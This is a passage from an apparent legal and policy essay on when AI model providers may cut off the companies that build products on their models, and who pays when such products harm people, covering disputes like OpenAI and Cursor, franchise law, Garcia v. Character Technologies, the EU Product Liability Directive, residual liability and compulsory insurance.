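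An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said more directly, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the business. By November 2025, Windsurf's menu included Claude models.

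In January 2026, according to press reports cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic also restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was itself Anthropic's customer. Seven months later, xAI's parent company owned Cursor, and Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power.

### Telling a safety ground from a commercial one

Anthropic gave no safety reason for restricting Windsurf. Its reasons were limited capacity and unwillingness to supply a competitor, both of which are commercial.

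OpenAI's reasons for dropping Cursor are harder to classify. Musk's admission was evidence that a company in the same group as Cursor had broken the ban on distillation, but such a ban mainly protects the provider's business. It also gives the public some protection, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but nobody had reported that Cursor was endangering its users. When a provider cites its terms of service, outsiders should therefore ask whom the specific term protects.

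An outsider can also ask whether the sanction fits the stated danger. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would collect its models' outputs, letting Cursor use the current models for another 76 days did little to prevent that. Withholding Astra made more sense, because a stronger model's answers would be more useful to a competitor. OpenAI was also willing to let developers use its models in Cursor with their own API keys, so the models' answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX owned. In partial defence of this arrangement, IDC says separate keys would give OpenAI a contract with each developer and could make misuse easier to trace.

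It also matters whether the provider gains from revoking access. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen OpenAI's Codex, which competes with Cursor. OpenAI would have lost revenue from Cursor, but a company may accept that to draw developers to its own product. OpenAI's stated reason may still be true, since a provider can have good reason to distrust a customer and also benefit from dropping it.

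Comparing how a provider treats similar customers is often more revealing. Anthropic restricted Windsurf when a competitor was about to buy it, but increased its support for Cursor after a competitor bought it. IDC suggests that Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power may explain the difference. That explanation is a guess, but the different treatment suggests that Anthropic had no fixed rule against supplying companies owned by its competitors.

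OpenAI's motive remains unclear after the December agreement. It may have used the threat of a cutoff to get safeguards it needed, or to get a better commercial deal. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the new protections are.

### Why providers want broad discretion

Providers can argue that they need to revoke access quickly and on incomplete evidence. They see only part of what a product does, and an integrator under suspicion has reason to hide the rest. Explaining a revocation in detail could teach a dishonest customer how to avoid detection next time. If courts could order a provider to keep supplying a customer during a dispute, any harm from the product might continue for months. The right to end a licence also helps a trademark owner show that it controls quality.

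Some breaches are also impossible to undo. If OpenAI had waited for proof that SpaceX was training Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models, SpaceX would already have had those outputs. Similarly, a provider that learns that a customer is planning a cyberattack should not have to wait for the attack before revoking access.

These are good reasons to let providers act early, but they don't justify secrecy or a final decision without review. Providers make mistakes, particularly when they rely on automated alerts, most of which may be false. A provider that wrongly cuts off a small integrator loses only that integrator's fees, but the integrator could lose its whole business.

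### Lessons from franchise law

Some American states limit a franchisor's power to end a contract. Wisconsin's Fair Dealership Law, which covers many franchises, requires the company to prove good cause. This means the dealer failed to meet a reasonable and essential requirement that the company also applies to similar dealers, or acted in bad faith. The company usually has to give 90 days' written notice with all its reasons, and the notice is void if the dealer fixes the problem within 60 days. California's franchise law also requires good cause and generally allows at least 60 days to correct a failure.

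These laws protect people who have put their savings into a business that works only under one brand. Integrators are usually less dependent on one supplier. Windsurf offered more than 20 models in late 2025, and even the homework company could change providers after a few weeks of testing. A McDonald's franchisee can't switch to Burger King that easily. Most integrators therefore have a weak case for full franchise protection, though the case is stronger for one that has spent years adapting its product to a single model.

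OpenAI would have had trouble showing good cause under Wisconsin's test because it did not allege any failure by Cursor itself. California's rule on franchise sales fits this dispute better. A franchisor generally cannot block a sale to a buyer who meets its existing standards for new franchisees. OpenAI could similarly have published a rule that it will not supply large customers owned by a company that has trained a competing model on OpenAI's outputs. Cursor would then have known the risk before it agreed to the sale, and outsiders could have checked whether OpenAI applied the rule to everyone.

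Providers could adopt the main protections without a franchise statute. They should tell an integrator which product broke which rule and give an example, though they can keep their detection methods secret. Unless someone is in immediate danger, providers should give the integrator notice and time to fix the problem. Any appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and does not work on a product that competes with the integrator's.

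Providers should also publish how many accounts they warn, suspend and terminate, for what reasons, and how many appeals succeed. Apple already publishes figures on App Store removals and appeals. Model providers should add how many of the businesses they cut off compete with their own products. These totals could show that a provider terminates coding companies far more often than other companies, though they would not reveal the motive in any one case.

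### The neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan would go further and ban providers from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers. Their rule would cover access, price, speed and quality of service, and would also apply when a provider favours its own products. They compare it with net neutrality, which stops broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic over the rest. Providers could still sell different tiers of service, so long as they did not discriminate unfairly.

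Ramzanali and Rajan argue mainly that a few providers supply most of the market. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of spending on model APIs in 2025. These companies also sell products that compete with their customers', so they can use a "kill switch" against a customer that becomes a threat, or quietly slow its service. Defenders of the current market reply that a provider that mistreats customers will lose them to one with a better model. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that even a brief lead can do lasting damage when small advantages compound quickly.

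Cursor's experience partly supports both sides. Anthropic's offer of more computing power shows that competition can reduce the harm of losing a supplier. But no competitor could offer Astra, and developers who wanted it would have had to use it somewhere else.

Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic from restricting Windsurf. Whether it would have depends on what counts as a similar customer. Anthropic could argue that a company OpenAI is about to buy differs from an independent one, because OpenAI might learn from how that company uses Claude. A statute would need to specify whether ownership by a competitor is a legitimate reason to treat a customer differently.

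The proposal makes exceptions for unlawful activity, the AI efforts of adversarial nations, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. None of these clearly covers a lawful children's toy that gives bad advice about self-harm. A provider could still suspend the toymaker if it held every toymaker to the same standard, but a cautious provider might hesitate for fear of a discrimination claim. Congress could prevent this by adding an exception for serious harm to end users.

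Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress to a Federal Trade Commission rule, remedies in antitrust lawsuits or voluntary commitments. Their proposed bill also includes transparency requirements, which may be its most useful part for detecting throttling. A customer can measure its own delays but can't see whether the provider's own products get faster service.

### When harm is already under way

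Notice periods can be dangerous. The homework helper in the earlier example gave about 50 dangerous answers a month, so a 60-day period to fix it would allow about 100 more. Warning a dishonest integrator could also give it time to delete records or open a second account.

California's franchise law has an exception that lets a franchisor terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that continued operation would put public health or safety in imminent danger. Providers need a similar exception, but they could usually start with a suspension, which they can reverse if they are wrong. Before a provider suspends a live product, a member of its staff should confirm the evidence, by testing the product if the conversations are unavailable.

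After suspending a product, the provider should give its reasons the same day and hear an appeal within, say, three working days. The exception should cover danger to people but not the risk that a competitor will copy a model. Neither Cursor nor Windsurf would have met that standard, based on what OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly.

### Three invented cases

A provider choosing a sanction should compare the harm from leaving a product running with the harm from stopping it. The provider should normally start with the mildest sanction that would work, and move to a harsher one if the integrator does not respond.

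Suppose first that a parent sends the provider a recording of a talking toy fox describing sex to a five-year-old, and an employee who buys the same toy gets similar answers that afternoon. The provider should suspend the toy's API key that day and leave the maker's other products running. A silent fox will disappoint children, and their parents may want refunds, but that is much less serious than letting more of these conversations happen. The provider should send the maker the employee's test conversations and restore access only after the repaired toy passes long tests.

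If the toy fox fails again, the provider should terminate the toymaker's account and watch for it returning under another name, since FoloToy may have found a way to regain access after its suspension. The provider could not cut off access if the toymaker were running a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers.

In the second case, the homework company is three weeks late with an annual report confirming that its parental alert works, and the only employee who handles the report is ill. The provider should send a warning and allow another 30 days, the period in the FTC's order for Facebook's outside developers. If the company still doesn't answer, the provider could refuse it new models and limit its traffic to the current level. The limit would keep the company from expanding but wouldn't slow the speaker for children who already use it.

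The provider should suspend the speaker only after a final deadline, because cutting off 5,000 children over late paperwork would be disproportionate. But it should keep to that deadline, or other companies will learn that they can ignore the reports. While it waits, the provider could test the alert itself. If the alert has stopped working, that is a safety fault, and the provider should act much faster.

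The third product is a tool that summarizes patients' records for nurses starting a shift. Twelve hospitals use it to produce 4,000 summaries a day. After an update, it omits a drug allergy from one summary in 2,000, or about two a day. Any of these omissions could kill someone, so the provider might want to suspend the tool at once.

But if it did so at seven in the evening, the night shift would start without summaries. Writing them by hand at six minutes each would take 400 hours of staff time a day, and hurried nurses would make mistakes. Checking every patient's allergies against the original record might take a minute per patient, or about 67 hours a day. That is five to six hours per hospital, a heavy burden but probably manageable for a few days.

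The provider should therefore make sure every hospital hears about the fault that evening, and require the company to put a warning on each summary. It should also stop the company from adding new hospitals and give it a few days to fix the fault. Removing the allergy section would not be enough, because nurses might assume that a patient with no listed allergies had none. If the company refused to cooperate, the provider could revoke its access on a date that gave the hospitals time to move to another tool.

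A different fault could justify an immediate suspension. If the tool invented plausible drug doses and nurses had no quick way to check them, leaving it running could be more dangerous than a night without summaries. The provider cannot easily judge this alone, so it should ask the hospitals' clinical staff before it acts. The provider should also have asked the company for a backup plan before the tool went live. EU law similarly requires banks to have an exit plan for their critical technology suppliers. The backup could be as simple as a second model the company has already tested, or a paper form that nurses practise using twice a year.

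## Who pays when an integrated product does harm

Suspending a dangerous product protects future users but doesn't compensate the people it has already hurt. If the homework helper injures a child, the family could sue the ten-person company that made it, the provider of its model, or both. Product liability law determines whether the family can recover anything from either company, and the two companies divide the cost according to their contract.

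### What the contracts cover

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through the customer's own application. Customers must also indemnify OpenAI, which means covering its losses from specified claims. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's business terms apply this to outsiders' claims that arise from a customer's use of the service or breach of the agreement, and the customer must cover OpenAI's legal costs as well. ConductAtlas also lists a customer indemnity in Anthropic's commercial terms. As is usual in business software contracts, providers supply the service "as is", without promising that the model's replies will be correct, and cap most of what they could owe a customer at about a year's fees. For the homework company, that would be roughly $54,000.

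In return, providers indemnify customers against copyright and similar claims, but not against claims for injuries. OpenAI covers API customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer or its end users knew or should have known of the problem. ConductAtlas quotes a further exception for output that was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. The homework company filters each reply and turns it into speech with separate software, so it might lose even this protection. Anthropic makes a comparable promise to customers who follow its terms, according to ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*, which counts such clauses on 228 of the 352 platforms ConductAtlas tracks.

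If the child's family sued only the homework company, the company could not use these indemnities to make the provider pay. If the family sued the provider and won, the provider might be able to demand reimbursement from the company. But an indemnity covers only what the business that gives it can pay, and a company with $1 million cannot reimburse $50 million.

These terms do not limit the family's claim, because the family never agreed to them. The homework company may have asked the parent to accept its own terms, but under American law a disclaimer generally does not protect the seller of a new product from a personal injury claim.

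For more than a century, manufacturers have owed a duty of care to people they have no contract with. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), MacPherson was injured when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. New York's highest court held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care and should have inspected the wheel. The court left open whether he could also have sued the wheel's maker.

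### When the maker of a part is liable

Later courts allowed claims against component makers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Florida's rule, which comes from an influential summary of American product law. A component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a component that wasn't defective if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

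A company that sells a toymaker a motor that isn't defective is therefore not liable just because the toymaker puts it where it can trap a child's fingers. The company might be liable if its engineers helped decide where the motor should go, but ordinary cooperation is not enough. In a 2006 case that the Florida court cites, a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the judge held that this alone was not substantial participation.

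According to the summary's commentary, a broader rule would force sellers of parts to scrutinise products they had no role in developing. Component law thus starts from nearly the opposite position to American trademark law, under which a licensor is expected to check what its licensees sell. Component law assumes that the seller has nothing more to do with a part after delivering it. This assumption fits a motor or a downloaded model much better than a model that runs on the provider's servers each time it answers a child.

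Many claims over defective products involve strict liability, which means the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In a negligence claim, the family would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. Garcia sued the app's maker Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

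According to the complaint, Shazeer and De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google, which declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was invented and first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. From May 2023, Google's cloud business supplied the specialised chips the app needed. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

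Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence. At that stage a judge must assume the complaint's allegations are true and decide whether they would support a claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue, including the claim against Google as a component maker.

Part of Garcia's theory failed because Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed technology to this particular app and provided computing power the app could not have existed without. Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in the integration. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Setzer to attach too much meaning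 to its words.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires that a supplier actually knew, not just that it should have known. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. The claim also requires substantial help, which a generic business service does not provide. Conway contrasted Google's cloud services, which were allegedly tailored to Character Technologies' needs, with Twitter's services in a 2023 Supreme Court case, where terrorists had used the site like everyone else.

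The defendants argued that an app is a service, so product liability law did not apply. Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it. Conway was also not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman argues that the line between an app's design and its ideas is illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman also notes that Google could not yet present evidence of any corrective steps after 2021. Such evidence might have changed the finding on Google's knowledge.

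Google denied the central allegation. A spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) said Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it". No court decided whether that was true. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that the defendants failed to get permission for an early appeal. In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies also agreed to settle related lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

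The ruling therefore shows that a claim against a model's supplier can survive an early motion to dismiss in one federal court. The court did not decide whether Google supplied a component, whether the model was defective, or whether the model caused the death.

### How an ordinary API supplier differs

Google could argue that the app contained none of its technology. An ordinary API supplier whose model writes every reply can hardly argue that, so it is more clearly a component maker than Google was. The family would still have to show that the model was defective.

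The ordinary supplier has a stronger defense on substantial participation. It offers the same model to everyone on standard terms and usually has no part in designing the finished product, so it resembles Twitter more than Google in Conway's comparison. A provider that assigns engineers to help a large customer write its system prompt and build its filters would be closer to Google's alleged role. Requiring a toymaker to add an alert probably falls between the two, and courts have not yet decided how much involvement counts as substantial participation for AI. Vicarious liability is a separate question, which depends on control over the company rather than on a defective part.

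The table applies these rules to the homework helper.

| What went wrong | The homework company | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| The model encourages self-harm despite a sensible system prompt | Probably liable | Plausibly liable for a defective component |
| The model gives an answer suitable for adults, and the company does not filter it | Probably liable | Unlikely, unless it helped design the product |
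| The app has no parental alert | Probably liable | Unlikely, unless it helped design the app |
| The company's own retraining removed the model's safeguards | Probably liable | Unlikely, if the model was safe when supplied |

Even in the first row, the provider could argue that words caused the harm and that courts do not usually treat words as products. This defence may work better for the provider than for the homework company, because the company chose the age checks, the alert and the advertising, while the provider mostly contributed replies. The family could answer that it is objecting to a design choice, the way the provider trained the model to respond to distressed people.

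American courts may soon address this question further. McWaters and Stubblefield describe a gradual shift from treating software as a service to treating it as a product. In February 2026 a California court assigned a judge to a group of lawsuits against OpenAI titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". But those cases concern OpenAI's own chatbot, so they may decide when a model is defective without deciding what its provider owes for harm from another company's product built on it.

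### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

European law will settle some of these questions more directly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces will still cover products on sale before then.

The Directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but not information, such as the contents of an e-book. A provider could therefore argue that a dangerous answer is only information, though the family could reply that software that gives such answers to children is unsafe.

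The family has to prove that the product was defective, that someone suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of the needs of the group it is meant for. An answer that would be acceptable from an office assistant could therefore make a speaker for eight-year-olds defective.

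The maker of a component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was defective and made the product defective. Components include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, so a model that the speaker calls over the internet would probably qualify. The component maker has a defence if the product's design or the product maker's instructions caused the defect. A model provider could use this defence if the system prompt told the model to keep children talking for as long as possible, whatever they said.

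When both companies are liable, the family can claim the whole amount from either one. The company that pays can then recover a share from the other, which lawyers call recourse. If the homework company is bankrupt, its share falls on the provider instead of the family. Neither company can use a contract to reduce what it owes the family, but contracts can affect recourse. For example, the Directive upholds an agreement to waive recourse against a small business that supplied defective software, though a large model provider cannot rely on that provision.

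The Directive also helps when the maker is outside Europe. If a toymaker in Singapore sells a defective bear in Europe, the injured family can claim against the importer as well.

Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A toymaker that builds on such a model remains liable for the toy, but the family cannot claim compensation from the model's developer if the toymaker has no money. Courts may find it hard to apply the exemption to a company that gives away a model's weights but also sells access to the model.

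Under the Directive, the provider is still liable only if its own model was defective. If the model replied well and the child was harmed because the app had no alert, only the homework company's product was defective, and the provider would not have to pay.

### When the maker has too little money

Even a well-known AI company can run out of money. Investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in 2023, but it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after settling five cases earlier in the year, and reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It spent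 $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, so lawsuits were only part of the problem. To save money, it had switched from developing its own foundation models to retraining open-weight ones, which made it an integrator.

In December a buyer offered $24.7 million in cash for Character.AI's app and continuing business, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that a judge will consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. The buyer would then generally not inherit the company's old debts, and people with claims against the company would have to share the proceeds with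 its other creditors. The two cash offers total $44.7 million, which is less than a single $50 million judgment.

Most integrators are much smaller, and a small company's lack of money also weakens its reasons to be careful. To use invented figures, suppose a product has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and its maker has $1 million. A safety filter would cost $60,000 a year and halve the chance. The filter would prevent an expected $500,000 in losses each year, but it would save the company only $10,000 of that, because the company can't lose more than the $1 million it has.

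| Expected yearly cost | Without the filter | With the filter | Saved by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| The part the maker can pay | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The remaining $49 million | $980,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 |

The maker would have to spend $60,000 to save $10,000, so it skips the filter, even though the filter would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. More generally, let *d* be the reduction in the yearly chance of harm, *L* the loss and *W* the maker's wealth. Society gains from the filter if it costs less than *d* × *L*, but the maker saves only *d* × *W* when *W* is smaller than *L*. In this example, the maker would save more in expected liability than the filter costs only if the maker had more than $6 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

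If the law made the provider liable for the remaining $49 million, the provider would save $490,000 a year in expected liability by insisting on the filter. It could buy the filter for the maker and still save $430,000.

The example assumes that every injured person wins in court. If only one claim in ten succeeded, the provider's saving would fall to $49,000. That is less than the homework company pays for its model in a year, so a provider might not insist on the filter if doing so risked losing the customer. The provider would also need a way to check that the filter was working.

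### The case for making the provider pay the rest

Under residual liability, the provider would pay any damages the integrator could not. The new European rules come close to this when the model itself is defective. A broader version would also cover faults in the integrator's part of the product, such as a missing alert. The provider profits from the product and can make safeguards a condition of access. Injured people's compensation would also no longer depend on the finances of an integrator they may never have heard of.

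Interest in stricter liability is growing in the United States. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing to hold the makers and users of advanced models liable when the models are misused. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, and that it could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets.

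Residual liability would raise prices. Even with the filter, the provider in the example expects to pay $490,000 a year, which it would pass on to customers. If the product had 5,000 users, each would pay about $98 more a year, or $8 a month. The harm costs the same whoever pays for it, but without residual liability the injured people bear most of that cost. If customers would not pay the extra $8, the product may be doing more harm than good.

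That reasoning fails when a product benefits people who do not pay for it. A tool that helped public laboratories spot new diseases would protect millions of people who were not its customers, but strict liability could make it too expensive to offer, because the provider would pay for all the harm and collect little of the benefit. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) favors negligence partly because it gives more weight to such benefits. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted by JURIST, similarly fears that strict liability would discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm. The case for leniency is weaker for the homework helper, since most of its benefits go to the families who buy it.

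Residual liability would give a provider a financial reason to find out what each customer's product is for, because it could then charge more for riskier uses. Without that information, it would have to spread the cost of liability over all its customers, so a company that summarises meetings would help pay for injuries caused by another customer's toys.

A provider might also refuse risky customers. Google already bans the use of its API in products for minors, and a provider facing a $49 million bill could easily do the same. Goldman worries that the *Garcia* ruling could make any supplier of a model strictly liable for products built on it. This probably reads too much into the ruling, which rejected liability for publicly available technology. But Goldman is right that such liability would push providers to offer only their own products, and if they stopped supplying other companies,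 the largest providers would gain even more control of the market.

Legislators could reduce this danger by limiting residual liability to harm that a reasonable precaution would have prevented, and to products whose purpose the provider knew or could easily have learned. The provider in the example would then pay if it had not insisted on the $60,000 filter, but not for every injury that happened despite the filter. This rule is close to negligence, and it would provide less compensation but keep more products available.

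It would also suit open-weight models better. Their developers cannot insist on a filter and do not collect a fee that could cover the losses. Full residual liability would mostly discourage them from releasing models, without making existing products safer.

In the example, the maker stands to lose its $1 million under either rule, so its incentive to be careful does not change as long as the provider pays only after the maker's money has run out. Integrators are more likely to become careless if injured people claim directly from the provider and it does not recover the money from small integrators. The maker's business customers may also stop checking whether it can cover its liabilities, since they know that the provider can.

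Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, much as it can discourage providers from inspecting products. Strict liability removes one reason to avoid testing, because the provider pays whether or not it knew of the fault. But the test results could still help the family prove that the model was defective and caused the harm.

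The European Directive partly addresses this by letting courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence and requiring them to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But a company cannot disclose the results of a test it never ran. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, and calls for regulation that empowers government institutions or independent experts to make sure developers investigate risks properly. This is a convincing argument for requiring tests by law, but a less convincing one against compensation, since injured people need the money whether or not the provider investigated.

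Ramakrishnan proposes a smaller change to negligence law for American courts. If a model clearly violated people's legitimate expectations of safety, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help the family of a child whom a homework tutor had encouraged to self-harm, because the family could hardly reconstruct how the provider had trained the model. It would not help a family whose complaint was about the missing alert and whose only defendant was bankrupt.

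### Compulsory insurance

The law could instead require integrators to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers. If the maker in the example had to insure the $49 million it could not pay, a fair premium would be about $980,000 a year without the filter and $490,000 with it, before the insurer's own costs. The maker would then buy the filter for $60,000 to save $490,000 in premiums. Insurance can give the maker the same incentive as a company that could pay for all the harm, without making the provider liable for another company's mistakes.

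Few small companies could afford such a premium. A lower requirement would be much cheaper and could still lead the maker to buy the filter. With $10 million of cover, the fair premium would be about $200,000 without the filter and $100,000 with it, so the saving would still cover the filter's cost. But the injured people would recover at most $11 million of their $50 million loss, even counting the maker's own money. Legislators might therefore combine a modest insurance requirement with limited residual liability, or with a compensation fund that providers pay into.

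This works only if the insurer checks the filter and adjusts its price. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, did similar work, inspecting the boilers it insured because explosions were expensive. An insurer could demand test results from the homework company before agreeing to cover the speaker, which would partly offset the incentive not to investigate. The insurer would also do some of the supervision that the provider might otherwise have to do.

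AI is harder to insure than boilers because insurers have few past claims to base prices on and the product can change every week. Some insurers may prefer not to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI. A small toymaker could hold a general business policy and wrongly believe that it covered harm caused by the toy's conversations.

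Somebody would also have to check that integrators were insured. A provider could ask makers of children's products for an insurance certificate when they sign up, and confirm that it covers AI and names the right product. This would take minutes and would not require judging how well the product works. A company running a downloaded model would not sign up with a provider, so retailers or regulators would have to check instead.

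Insurance for integrators is least suited to faults in the model itself. Integrators' own mistakes, such as a homework company forgetting its parental alerts, usually happen independently, but one bad update to a popular model could make thousands of products dangerous at once. Their insurers would receive all the claims together and might be unable to pay them. The provider can test the update before release and withdraw it afterwards, which no integrator can do. It should therefore bear the risk of defects in its model and insure against them, while integrators insure the parts of the product that they design.
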